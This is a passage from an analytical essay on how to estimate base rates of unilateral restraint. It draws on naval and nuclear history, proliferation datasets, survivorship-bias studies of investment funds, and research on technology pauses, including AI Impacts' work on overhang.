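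The First Lord of the Admiralty later claimed to be glad that the four missing ships had not been built, because waiting would get Britain ships 30 percent better than the original Dreadnought. Lee said he would rather have ships of 70 percent efficiency on the day of the battle than twice as many perfect ones afterwards. He feared that Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's 10 at the start of 1911. After the alarm of 1909, Britain built so many that it entered the war in 1914 with 45 in service or under construction, against Germany's 26. The restraint may have reduced Britain's lead for a few years, but it didn't make Britain lose the race.

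The cut was fairly ordinary. A speaker in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* pointed out that governments had substantially reduced their declared programmes in each of the four financial years from 1903–4 to 1906–7. A researcher who searched only the estimates would find four reductions but would have to read the debates to learn whether any of them had to do with a rival, because budgets preserve amounts and dates better than reasons. When Robertson presented the 1906 cut, he told the Commons that the Admiralty's reasons were confidential.

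The British case also stretches the definition of unilateral restraint, because Britain slowed its production of dreadnoughts without giving them up. The number of armoured ships under construction fell from sixteen in April 1906 to eleven in April 1908, according to Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1908-9*. Counting this alongside cases where a country abandoned a weapon altogether would be misleading.

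### Reductions that nobody copied

Peace campaigners before 1914 collected examples of countries that had cut their forces unilaterally, and most are now obscure. France reduced its yearly contingent of recruits from 100,000 men to 90,000 in March 1870. Uruguay's president reported in 1888 that the country had cut its forces by a quarter. Brazil turned down an invitation to the first Hague conference on the grounds that it had already sold its warships, closed some of its arsenals and reduced its army. A Serbian delegate told that conference that his country had cut its peacetime forces by a quarter. At a peace congress in 1908, an Italian campaigner claimed that Italy had begun to disarm several years earlier and that no other country had followed.

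Most of these cases fall outside the definition used here because they involve soldiers rather than a technology. Brazil's warships come closest to meeting it. The cases still illustrate what kind of restraint gets forgotten, since none of the reductions started a treaty or made a leader famous. Several also lack the information a coder would need, such as the name of the main rival or evidence that the government could have afforded to continue. Brazil may simply have needed the money. The claims about Serbia and Italy came from people who wanted credit for their country.

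Without the French reduction, France would have had ten thousand more recruits, but they would have made little difference in the war with Prussia, because men called up that spring would hardly have been trained by the summer. The reduction still looks the most like exploited restraint, because France went to war four months later and lost badly, and a historian who knows how a war ended can easily blame the outcome on an earlier cut. Records of peace congresses include small reductions that governments were happy to announce, but are unlikely to include those they regretted.

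### Two halts in nuclear testing

People remembered the failure of the nuclear test moratorium that Nikita Khrushchev began in 1958 and broke three years later. Both sides had refrained from testing for a time, so a researcher coding the case in 1960 would have recorded the restraint as matched.

Whether the Soviet Union exploited American restraint depends on what it was doing before it resumed nuclear testing. If its scientists were preparing a new series of tests while the United States refrained from testing, the moratorium gave them a head start. If its leaders decided to resume only when relations got worse, they broke a promise without having planned to take advantage of the moratorium. Historians could tell which happened from dated orders to the test sites, but not from the date of the first test.

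Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, recalled that many members of the Reagan administration remembered 1958 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Bidgood and Revill quote him to explain why Washington distrusted the moratorium that Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1985. One failed case can therefore make a later one more likely to fail, which is a problem for anyone who treats cases of restraint as independent trials.

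In June 1985, before Gorbachev began his 19-month halt, he proposed a joint one to President Reagan. When he decided to act alone, he wrote to Reagan only a day before he told the public. Matlock wrote that Soviet leaders usually did this when they didn't expect agreement. The Americans hurried to invite Soviet experts to a test in Nevada, to have an answer to what one internal memorandum called "the Soviet ploy". The Soviet news agency then dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

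Washington's refusal was indifference rather than exploitation, but Gorbachev's restraint may have been partly self-interested. Some American officials suspected he wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, and a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could constrain American work on directed-energy weapons. If that was one of his aims, accepting the offer would have restricted Washington more than Moscow, at least in the field Reagan cared about most.

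### Whether the 1985 moratorium bore fruit by 1992

Supporters of the moratorium can point to what followed. Experts from the two countries met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 their governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site, and later that year they ran a joint verification experiment. In 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union began a one-year halt in testing in 1991, and Congress legislated an American one in 1992.

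Bidgood and Revill think the 1985 moratorium contributed to the steps up to 1990. The timing fits, since the first Geneva meeting took place while the moratorium was still in effect. They also cite scholars who believe Gorbachev's persistence weakened Western suspicion and improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public and some of its allies. A friendlier public could have made Congress more willing to act in 1992.

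But the steps before 1990 look more like what Washington had wanted from the start. Reagan had proposed reciprocal visits to test sites in a speech to the United Nations in September 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. His administration's declared priority throughout was better verification for the two older treaties, and it got that. Gorbachev had asked for an end to testing, which didn't come until 1992.

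The American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 is closer to what Gorbachev wanted from his 1985 moratorium, but the physicist Frank von Hippel credits the Soviet halt of 1991, which began more than four years after that moratorium had ended. By 1992 the Soviet Union had also collapsed. The 1985 moratorium may have helped a little, but anyone who credits it with the American halt has to explain why Congress would not have acted without it, given everything else that had changed.

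### Diaries, interviews and the other side's papers

Some episodes are known only because someone in the room wrote them down. One is the Soviet leadership's refusal to scrap its bomber force in 1991, which Anatoly Chernyaev recorded in his diary. The announcement that followed listed what the Soviet Union would give up, and the government had no reason to mention what it had decided to keep. Diaries like this are valuable for calculating how often actors hold back, because they record cases where people were tempted to stop but went ahead.

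Memoirs by officials who lost an argument over restraint should be especially useful for finding cases where it was exploited. An official who opposed a cut and then watched a rival pull ahead knows the story and has a motive to tell it, but he also has a motive to exaggerate the rival's gains. His memoir is more reliable evidence that the decision was made than of its consequences, so a coder should look for a document from the period before accepting his account of what followed.

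Interviews have similar strengths. Trachtenberg and colleagues interviewed Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, who told them that the United States had removed multiple warheads from its land-based missiles and that Moscow had not done the same. This is a plausible case of unmatched restraint that someone collecting successes would be unlikely to choose. But Miller was arguing that it was "absurd" to expect Russia to copy American restraint, so he didn't choose the example at random either. His remark also doesn't establish that Moscow gained anything from the American decision.

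Rivals may well ignore restraint most of the time. Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote Richard Foster, an analyst at the Stanford Research Institute, who saw only a "vaguely discernible correlation" between changes in American and Soviet defence spending. Some new spending by one side provoked no reaction from the other. Foster was writing about build-ups as well as cuts, but if rivals often ignored new weapons, they could just as easily have ignored a decision not to build them.

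A rival's archives are the best source for telling whether it exploited another state's restraint or was indifferent to it, but they are also the hardest to use. Bidgood and Revill could follow the American response to the 1985 moratorium through memoranda and Reagan's diary, but they found much less archival material on how Gorbachev came to propose it. The Soviet estimate of how much the 1991 cuts would save is now in California, among the papers of the official who wrote it. Historians are more likely to recover cases from countries whose officials kept papers and whose governments later fell or opened up, so a stable and secretive rival could have exploited more restraint than they will be able to prove.

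### Fund managers who stayed out

Firms that hold back and suffer for it are harder to trace, because a company that closes doesn't have to leave its papers to a library. Investment management is a partial exception, because regulators and clients kept records of what happened to managers who refused to invest in a technology. Refusing to invest in a technology is different from refusing to develop it, but these managers faced a similar choice.

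In the late 1990s, technology shares rose far above what many professional investors thought they were worth. Managers who refused to buy them fell behind their competitors and began to lose clients. Julian Robertson, whose firm Tiger Management had been one of the largest hedge fund companies in the world, announced in March 2000 that he would close his funds. The Nasdaq index, which contained many of the technology companies, peaked that month. Robertson had been right about the shares but was out of business before he could benefit. He had also lost a great deal of money on the Japanese yen in 1998, so his refusal to buy technology shares only partly explains the closure.

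Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, used the quarterly reports that large investors must file with American regulators to find out what other hedge funds had done. They found that hedge funds had invested heavily in technology shares, although economists had often assumed that well-informed investors would bet against inflated prices and bring them down. The funds seem to have understood that prices were inflated, since they reduced their holdings in many of the shares before the prices fell.

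Robertson's rivals gained some of the clients he lost, but his refusal to buy technology shares wasn't their reason for buying them. Under the coding scheme, they count as indifferent to his restraint. His restraint still ruined him, because his clients could compare his results with his rivals' every month. So restrainers can disappear from the record even when nobody sets out to exploit them. The risk is greatest where customers or investors can leave quickly.

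A register of closed firms would show that Tiger Management had existed and when it shut, but not what Robertson had declined to buy. A researcher would need letters to investors, board minutes or regulatory filings to learn that, and most small companies leave few of these. Registers are a good starting point because they include failures, but someone still has to find out which failures involved restraint.

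### How researchers measured the missing funds

Financial economists have had to deal with survivorship bias for decades because commercial databases often dropped a fund's history when the fund closed. The remaining funds showed better results than investors as a group had earned.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, measured the difference by starting from the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following them forward. Many of the funds that disappeared had merged into others. In those cases the researchers used the terms of the merger to work out what the original investors had received, so that a fund's record did not simply stop on the day it vanished. They then compared the survivors with the whole group:

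survivorship bias = average performance of surviving funds − average performance of all funds

Performance here means risk-adjusted return. The bias came to about 0.9 percentage points a year, and was larger among small funds, which are more likely to close. An extra 0.9 percent a year compounds to almost 20 percent over two decades.

Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that leaving out failed funds can also make it look as though good managers stay good, even if none of them has any skill. This happens because some managers take bigger risks than others, and the risk-takers who remain in the database are the ones whose risks paid off.

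Suppose, for example, that there are 100 cautious funds that always match the market, and 100 bold ones that each beat it by 20 percent or trail it by 20 percent every year, depending on a coin toss. A bold fund closes after its first bad year, and the database deletes its history. Fifty bold funds close in the first year and 25 in the second, which leaves 100 cautious funds and 25 bold ones that beat the market twice. Half of the 50 funds that did best in the first year failed in the second. But in the database, the best funds of the first year are exactly the best funds of the second, so an investor might reasonably conclude that good performance lasts.

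Suppose historians remember only the states that held back and came to no harm. Those that took this risk several times would seem good at judging when restraint was safe, because the states that took the same risk and suffered for it would be missing from the comparison.

Studies of restraint can use the same method as Elton and colleagues, who started with a list of every fund present at the outset and then traced what became of each. Their figure of 0.9 percentage points applies to American funds and cannot be carried over to weapons or products. The method was possible because somebody had listed the funds in 1976 without knowing which would last. No comparable list exists for restraint in general, but some fields have one, and researchers can draw their cases from those.

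### What each source can recover

A researcher working without such a list has to combine sources, because each kind of record was made for a purpose that had little to do with studying restraint. The files of cancelled programmes, for example, often contain contracts, test results and plans for later spending, which help show that a government could have continued and what it expected to gain. But a programme has to reach a certain size before it has such a file, and the file may give "cost" as the reason for cancellation when the real reason was political.

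| Source | Missing cases it can recover | Cases it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and rejected estimates | Reductions with a date and a price, including unmatched ones | Secret programmes; decisions made before anyone asked for money |
| Files of cancelled programmes | Costly projects that an actor was able to continue | Small or early projects; the real reason, if officials hid it |
| Opposition speeches and inquiries | Restraint that critics thought had helped a rival | Restraint that both parties supported; quiet successes |
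| Memoirs, diaries and interviews | Options that leaders considered and refused; the losing side of an argument | Cases where every witness stayed silent or died |
| A rival's archives | Whether the rival noticed the restraint and changed its plans | Rivals that still keep their files closed |
| Registers of firms that closed | Restrainers that failed, as part of a list of all failures | What the firm declined to do, and why |

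Most of these sources over-represent expensive decisions by governments that kept good records and allowed public debate. Searching harder would therefore add many British and American cases before it added many Chinese or Soviet ones. Opposition politicians look for restraint that went wrong, while peace campaigners look for restraint that others should copy, so it helps to read both for the same period. Even then, both can miss the same secret programme, so its absence from their accounts doesn't show that it never existed.

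### Projects dropped before anyone recorded a choice

None of these methods will find a project that two engineers decided against in an informal conversation. Maas's argument that people undercount restraint applies most strongly here, because an idea that never reached a budget committee leaves no cancelled project to count. Counting such ideas could raise the apparent rate of matching, whereas most of the missing cases described so far would lower it.

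A few kinds of records can cover earlier stages of a project than budgets do. Funding bodies may keep the applications they turned down, and laboratories may keep notebooks from projects that were never named. Patent offices hold designs that their owners never used. Researchers can also interview scientists about what they chose not to propose, preferably before the scientists retire and begin to embellish their accounts. They can also start with a technology that one country built and look at what similar laboratories elsewhere were doing at the time. This comparison won't help with technologies that nobody built, which are the ones most likely to be missing from the historical record.

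The strongest candidates for unilateral restraint among these ideas are those that a well-funded laboratory dropped while building something similar, since the similar project shows that it had the people and equipment. A researcher would still need evidence that somebody wanted to build the dropped idea. Without a budget request or proposal, that evidence might be a single remark in a letter.

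## Drawing cases from complete populations

The list of mutual funds that Elton, Gruber and Blake started from is what statisticians call a sampling frame. If a frame includes every eligible actor, however its decision turned out, successes and failures are equally likely to be recorded, and neither looks more common than it was. A researcher without time to study every case can pick some at random.

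### Why the list has to come first

A rule for selecting cases can cause the same bias as choosing them by outcome, even if the rule never mentions the outcome. Geddes showed this by testing the claim that repressing labour helps an economy grow. She found no such relationship across developing countries in general, but in seven East Asian countries, including slower growers such as the Philippines, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Nobody had picked these seven for their growth. However, income per head in East Asia grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year between 1960 and 1982, against 1.0 percent in Africa, so picking the region largely meant picking fast growers.

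A researcher who drew cases of restraint from the history of arms talks would have the same problem. Even a complete set of the proposals discussed there, including those that failed, would over-represent rivals who were willing to negotiate.

Geddes's test of a theory of revolution shows a better procedure. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had concluded from studying France, Russia and China that foreign military threats contributed to nearly every revolutionary crisis. Geddes first listed nine Latin American countries that had the kind of landowners and villages Skocpol thought a revolution needed. She then looked for every lost war in which one of them was invaded or gave up territory, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. She found eight such defeats. Only one was followed by a revolution, in Bolivia in 1952, while the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua followed no recent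 defeat. Geddes admitted that she hadn't chosen the countries at random and that losing a war was a crude measure of threat. But she had settled which countries were eligible and how long to wait, whereas the compilers of the restraint lists never fixed a waiting period.

*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers to include a non-event only where the event was possible. By that rule, Iceland's lack of nuclear weapons is no evidence about restraint. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, out of roughly 190 in the world today, and most of the others never had the means or the wish to build them. Counting all the others as cases of restraint would produce a misleading rate of 95 percent.

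The rule is harder to apply when possibility comes in degrees. *Appendix F*, a later discussion of how to choose negative cases, calls the guidelines ideal but not always practical, and better suited to theories built from yes-or-no conditions than to theories about probabilities. Romania, for example, began illegal plutonium research in 1985 and had extracted 100 milligrams by the time the regime fell in 1989. A crude bomb would have needed eight kilograms, 80,000 times as much. A former director of the country's nuclear research institute thought Romania would have had enough by about 2000. A bomb was therefore possible for Romania eventually, but hardly in 1989. The compiler of a frame has to decide how close to a bomb a country must have been to be included, before looking at which countries built one.

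### Countries that considered the bomb

Nuclear weapons have the best sampling frames of any technology in the debate, because governments and scholars have watched for new programmes since the 1940s. They also offer the best chance of finding restraint over something that actors badly wanted. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a data set that separates three stages on the way to a weapon, which later users call exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Scholars still dispute these categories, but PNNL, an American government laboratory, treated them as the "truth" when it tested its own model of which states would seek the bomb.

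Which countries count as cases depends largely on the definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which relies mainly on a later data set by the political scientist Philipp Bleek, counts a country as considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether to acquire them, or if they improve its capabilities without a dedicated programme. A country is pursuing them if it has an active programme to get a weapon or to be able to build one at short notice. It possesses them once it has a nuclear explosive it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one.

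Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts some 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. Another copy of the abstract gives 16 instead of 17, which makes little difference here. The share of countries that had not acquired the bomb by the time of the count depends heavily on the starting point. It is 68 percent (21 of 31) among countries that explored a programme, but 41 percent (7 of 17) among those that launched one.

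Most governments that committed to a programme went on to get the weapon. Maas's claim in Verfassungsblog that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered is therefore right only because it includes the ones they merely considered.

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, show who each country was afraid of, which Bleek's totals don't. They list the adversaries and nuclear-armed allies of the country behind each of 31 programmes. Bleek's total is also 31, but that is a coincidence. Monteiro and Debs count programmes, so Australia, Iran, Taiwan and Yugoslavia each appear twice and the list covers only 27 countries. Ten programmes ended with a bomb and 19 without one. The other two, one in Iran and one in Syria, had no end date when the list was compiled. Leaving those two out, 19 of 29 programmes, or 66 percent, ended without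 a bomb.

A second attempt followed four of the 19 endings. Australia and Iran started again after six years, Taiwan after ten and Yugoslavia after thirteen. A coder who closed the Yugoslav case in 1970 would have recorded nine years of restraint and no second attempt.

Scholars also disagree about which countries belong on the list. Monteiro and Debs leave out Indonesia, which announced in the mid-1960s that it meant to acquire nuclear weapons but apparently never considered investing in the technology. Jo and Gartzke, who use a stricter rule, drop Australia's programme of the 1950s because it was part of a British project, and Egypt's because Egypt never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium. Each omission removes a country that did not get the bomb, and so lowers the apparent rate of restraint.

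A list based on ability alone would include the Netherlands, which can enrich uranium, the hardest step towards one kind of bomb. It has never had a weapons programme, and Monteiro and Debs don't list it. Finding out whether its governments held back or were never tempted would require research in the Dutch archives.

Secret programmes create the opposite bias. Syria's is on the list largely because Israel bombed one of its facilities in 2007, and scholars still know little about it. A government that secretly explored the bomb and dropped the idea could have escaped notice, while one that built a bomb would find it hard to hide for decades. The list therefore probably misses more cases of restraint than of building.

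### Whether protection explains restraint

A common explanation for nuclear restraint is that the countries concerned had a powerful friend. Most of the countries that stopped while facing an adversary did have one. Monteiro and Debs's table also makes it possible to check the countries that went ahead:

| Situation | Ended without a bomb | Ended with a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Had a nuclear-armed ally | 10 | 8 |
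| Had an adversary but no nuclear-armed ally | 6 | 2 |
| No identified adversary | 3 | 0 |

Eight of the ten countries that built the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally. Of the programmes with such an ally, 56 percent ended without a weapon, compared with 75 percent of those that had an adversary and no such ally. Someone who read only about Sweden, Australia and West Germany would conclude that an ally's protection leads to restraint, which is the mistake Geddes found in the research on labour.

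Protection could still be useful. The second row has only eight programmes, and the two that produced a bomb were those of the United States and the Soviet Union. The rule for coding allies is also coarse. It counts the Soviet Union as China's ally in 1964 because of an old treaty, although the two governments had fallen out by then. Protection may also persuade countries never to start a programme, and those countries are not in the sampling frame.

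Sweden worked on nuclear weapons from 1954 to 1969. It lay under the flight path of both superpowers' bombers and saw the Soviet Union as the threat. It was officially neutral but made preparations to receive Western help in a war, and the evidence suggests that the United States expected to provide it. Monteiro and Debs therefore code the United States as Sweden's informal ally. Sweden ended its program without any Soviet concession, but its leaders had some reason to think that American nuclear weapons would protect them.

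Switzerland is a useful comparison with Sweden because it stopped pursuing nuclear weapons in the same year and faced the same adversary. The Swiss had been interested in tactical nuclear weapons and atomic anti-aircraft missiles. Monteiro and Debs found no evidence that Switzerland and the United States had planned for American help, so an informal guarantee can't explain the Swiss decision, though it might explain the Swedish one. But Switzerland had friendly neighbours, and a Soviet army would have had to cross other countries to reach it.

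Both decisions coincided with the arrival of the binding Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty required Sweden and Switzerland to stay without nuclear weapons but allowed their main adversary, the Soviet Union, to keep its own, so joining was still a one-sided sacrifice with respect to that adversary. A coder who ends every episode when a treaty takes effect would record only about a year of unilateral restraint for each country.

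### Pressure, bargains and lack of means

Taiwan clearly wanted the bomb. After China tested one in 1964, Chiang Kai-shek asked President Johnson to attack the Chinese programme, and Johnson refused. Taiwan then began its own programme and gave it up in 1977 under American pressure. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan soon afterwards, and in 1987 Taiwan tried again. Its leaders had given up something they valued highly because their protector insisted, and the second attempt suggests they still wanted the bomb.

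Six programmes ended without a bomb although the country had an adversary and no nuclear-armed ally. Two of these are plainly not unilateral restraint. Iraq had to accept inspectors after losing a war in 1991. Libya traded its programme away in 2003. A review in Tripoli in 1990–91 had concluded that the United States was more likely to attack now that the Soviet Union could no longer restrain it. Libya offered several times to give up the programme in exchange for normal relations, was rebuffed, and stepped up its nuclear work in the mid-1990s before the United States accepted.

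The other four are Algeria's programme, Switzerland's, and both of Yugoslavia's. Of the cases in the frame, these come closest to restraint under threat without a protector, and none of them is famous. Even these states may not have chosen freely. Switzerland and Yugoslavia had between 1 and 4 percent of the Soviet Union's national power on the index that Monteiro and Debs use, and a country that weak might stop because it feared a preventive attack. Checking this would require reading the Swiss, Yugoslav and Algerian files.

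South Africa is the best-known case of nuclear disarmament, but in this frame it counts as a country that went ahead, because its entry ends in 1979, when it acquired the bomb. Wellerstein records in *Proliferation, Nuclear* that it built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. A researcher studying countries that give up finished weapons needs to start instead with the ten that acquired them, and would find that one gave them up.

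We can also learn little about rivals from South Africa's decision. Monteiro and Debs identify Angola as the adversary. Cuban troops and Soviet arms supported Angola's government, but it had no nuclear programme with which to match South Africa's restraint or exploit it. Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops, so the arsenal had lost much of its purpose before South Africa dismantled it. The white government was also on its way out of power and may not have wanted its successor to inherit the weapons.

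Ukraine is the case people most often cite to show that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous. It had Soviet warheads on its territory in 1991 and agreed in 1994 to give them up in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Our World in Data doesn't count Ukraine as having possessed nuclear weapons, because it never had operational control of them. Ukraine might have gained control in time, though Russia and the United States would both have tried to prevent it. Even if Ukraine is counted as having had nuclear weapons to give up, its decision doesn't meet the definition of unilateral restraint used here, because it was part of a bargain.

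A rule that excludes inherited weapons leaves out Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Ukraine. All three gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory, and Russia has invaded only Ukraine, so the rule omits more than the prominent failure, even if that omission may look like special pleading for restraint. A writer who wants to include inherited weapons should include all three countries, because including only Ukraine or only Kazakhstan would mean choosing a case by its outcome. Even with all three included, it would remain unclear whether Russia would have invaded a Ukraine that had tried to keep its warheads.

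A table with one row per nuclear programme can hide restraint by countries that eventually built weapons. It would record only that India got the bomb, which Monteiro and Debs date to 1974, when India tested a nuclear device. But India then built no usable weapons until the late 1980s, although China already had the bomb and Pakistan had been working on one since 1972. India held back for more than a decade without signing a treaty, while Pakistan continued its programme. This looks like a better example of unilateral restraint that involved sacrifice than most of those on the published lists.

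### How often adversaries followed

Monteiro and Debs's table also gives a rough estimate of the rate of matching. It lists an adversary for 16 of the 19 programmes that ended without a bomb. In all 16 cases, at least one adversary had nuclear weapons or was working on them at the time. None of those adversaries gave up its weapons or its programme within the next five years, so the estimated rate of matching is zero.

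That result was close to inevitable. The adversary was usually the Soviet Union, China or the United States, and none of them was going to disarm because Sweden or Libya had stopped. These cases are a poor guide to what happens between countries of similar power. Cases where neither side had the bomb yet are more informative. South Korea stopped in 1976, and North Korea acquired a weapon thirty years later. Iran stopped in 1978, and Iraq continued until 1991. Algeria stopped in 1993, ten years before Libya did. No rival matched the decision within five years, but three cases can't support much of a conclusion, and outsiders influenced several of these decisions.

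The most promising example of matching is missing from the 16. Argentina and Brazil both ended their programmes in 1990 with a joint declaration, after their presidents had spent several years visiting each other's nuclear sites. Monteiro and Debs find little evidence that the two were nuclear rivals, as many writers describe them, and record no adversary for either. They note that the two governments had worked together against American restrictions on nuclear technology since the 1960s. In 1973 Argentina also turned down a German reactor offer that included the latest enrichment technology and bought a Canadian reactor instead, which suggests it was not in a hurry to build a bomb.

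If a coder counted Argentina and Brazil as rivals, two of the 18 cases, or 11 percent, would be matched. If Monteiro and Debs are right, the two countries weren't tempted in the first place and belong in neither the numerator nor the denominator. When two countries both stop, historians tend to conclude that they were never really competing, which can remove a matched case from the count. The evidence does seem to favour Monteiro and Debs here. Their table also doesn't record whether any adversary took advantage of a programme's end.

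### Lists of rivalries and initiatives

Other researchers have started from rivals that were already arming against each other. In 2020, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why such rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons when an agreement could preserve the balance between them at a lower cost. They argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see enough to help its enemy attack it. Often no level of inspection is both high enough for states that fear being cheated and low enough for states that fear being attacked.

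This kind of frame measures how often arming rivals reach an agreement. It can't show how often states hold back or how often their rivals match them, because an agreement is a bargain and the frame excludes pairs of countries that both refrained from the start. A state that holds back without a treaty doesn't have to admit inspectors, so it avoids the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, but its rival then has little reason to believe it. The Soviet officers who doubted that the United States had closed its biological weapons programme were in that position.

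McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the research organisation CNA, makes a similar point about inspection, recommending checks invasive enough to catch cheating but not so invasive that they amount to spying. McDonnell also started by searching the history of American nuclear policy for every significant attempt to cooperate with a great-power rival, including those that failed, which provided something close to a sampling frame.

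From that list McDonnell picked three cases. One was a failure, President Eisenhower's proposal of July 1955 that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, which Moscow rejected two weeks later. One was a success, the understanding on NATO's nuclear weapons that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible. The third, the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61, counted as both. Choosing a mix of outcomes was a sensible way to compare their causes, but it means that the ratio of successes to failures in his sample doesn't reflect the ratio in the historical record. He also notes that all three cases are well documented, so the last step excluded cases that left few papers, even though the first step had included failures.

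The full list would be more useful than the three case studies for estimating a rate. It would show how often a rival agreed to Washington's proposals, but not how often Washington chose to hold back, since a decision to stop without asking for anything is not an attempt to cooperate. The word "significant" also needs a definition, because a proposal that led nowhere can look insignificant later.

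His account of the test moratorium complicates coding it as restraint. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did. The halt became firm only seven months later, after what McDonnell calls "many hurried tests". Each side had therefore brought forward some of the tests it was about to give up. A coder who counts from November 1958 will overestimate how much testing each side gave up.

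*Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (Rose, 1992) draws lessons from six American cases. It follows Rose's 1988 book on when such initiatives work, *US Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives*. In a conditional initiative, a state takes a step and makes its continuation depend on what the rival does. This is closer to unilateral restraint than a treaty is, and because the state has announced what it wants in return, a coder can tell fairly easily whether the rival provided it.

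A complete list of announced unilateral initiatives would be a good frame for estimating how often rivals match them. It could not be used to estimate how often governments hold back, and it would miss quiet decisions such as McNamara's ceiling on missile silos. With six cases, recoding one changes the rate by about 17 percentage points, so even a perfect set of six gives a very rough figure. Governments also seldom announce an offer they are sure the rival will refuse, unless they want the refusal for propaganda, so announced initiatives may not resemble the ones officials kept to themselves.

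### Technologies that paused

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched through technologies, not actors. He wanted to know whether a technology that stops improving because of a ban or a war later makes up the lost ground. The concern was that AI might leap forward after a pause because computer chips would have kept improving in the meantime. He went through a database of 135 technologies, most of them with cost and production figures, and 21 detailed case studies, several hundred graphs in all. He looked for steady progress, then a halt with an outside cause, then unusually fast progress back to the old trend.

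Heninger found one near match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Jet engines had improved enormously in the meantime, and the record rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators also had slow periods followed by fast ones, but the causes were technical. Heninger looked separately at bans that governments had reversed. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign that distillers came back with much cheaper methods, though he could find no direct figures on their costs.

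Heninger's search found very little catch-up growth, but it can't show how often anyone holds back. He looked for a particular shape of graph and didn't list all the outside pauses, so there is no total to compare his one example with. The database also includes only technologies with a long run of figures, which excludes any that everybody gave up early. To study restraint with these data, a researcher would have to list every halt first and then look up its cause.

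Heninger explains the lack of catch-up growth by arguing that temporary bans tend to last, because the people who won the ban are still organised when it comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has shrunk. Investors and young scientists also go elsewhere. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments that combined DNA from different sources. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules today are still tighter than they were before 1974. If this is typical, a government that plans to stop for five years should expect to lose more than five years of progress.

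But Heninger's graphs mostly show the progress of a whole technology. If a single country pauses while its rivals keep working, it can later copy them or hire their engineers, which may be faster than inventing everything itself. The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, with the help of spies. So a country that pauses alone might catch up faster than Heninger's evidence suggests, unless its rival has used the lead to stop it.

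The frames differ in what they can estimate:

| Frame | Rate of holding back | Rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Bleek: countries that at least explored the bomb | Yes; 68 percent of explorers, 41 percent of those that launched a programme | No, since the totals don't identify rivals |
| Monteiro and Debs: nuclear programmes | Yes; 66 percent of finished programmes | Roughly; none of 16, mostly against much stronger adversaries |
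| Coe and Vaynman: rivals who were arming | No | No; it gives the share that reached agreements |
| McDonnell: American attempts at nuclear cooperation | No | Only for proposals made to a rival |
| Rose: conditional American initiatives | No | Yes in principle, from six cases |
| Heninger: technologies with performance data | No | No |

The percentages for holding back include programmes that ended because of pressure, war or lack of means, so they overestimate voluntary restraint by countries that could have continued.

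### What a list of firms would need

No comparable sampling frame exists for companies that hold back from developing a technology. The closest equivalent is the quarterly reports that Brunnermeier and Nagel used to study hedge funds. The reports include funds that later closed, and the regulator collected them without knowing which funds would turn out to be right.

For developers, the best starting point is probably a licence or permit that a company needs before it can do the work. A list of everyone who held it on a given date identifies firms that were able to proceed, including those that later failed or merged. A register of drug trials is less suitable because it omits companies that decided against a trial. It lists only the trials that companies began, often with a brief reason if one stopped.

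The researcher would also need the date when the new technology became available to all the licence holders, and some record of why each firm declined. Suppose 40 firms could make a new product and 12 had not done so five years later. Board minutes show that nine of the 12 expected to lose money on it and three were worried about harm to the public. Assuming that all 28 firms that went ahead expected a profit, the rate of holding back is 3 out of the 31 firms that expected one, or about 10 percent. Someone without the minutes would report 12 out of 40, or 30 percent.

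Matching is harder to define for firms than for states, because most firms have many competitors. If each of five competitors independently has a 30 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 0.3 to the power of five, or about 1 in 400. If matching required every competitor to hold back, restraint in a crowded industry would therefore almost always look unmatched, even when each firm had a substantial chance of holding back. The compiler should instead name each firm's main competitor on the starting date, using market shares from before the decision. Later shares could select firms that became the main competitor by selling the new product, and if that happened in every case, the measured rate of matching would be zero.

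## Calculating a base rate from an incomplete record

A researcher who has coded a set of cases can calculate a rate by dividing one count by another. The rate may be unreliable if the set is small, cases are missing, or several cases depend on one another. The methods for handling these problems are easiest to follow with invented numbers.

### Twelve invented episodes

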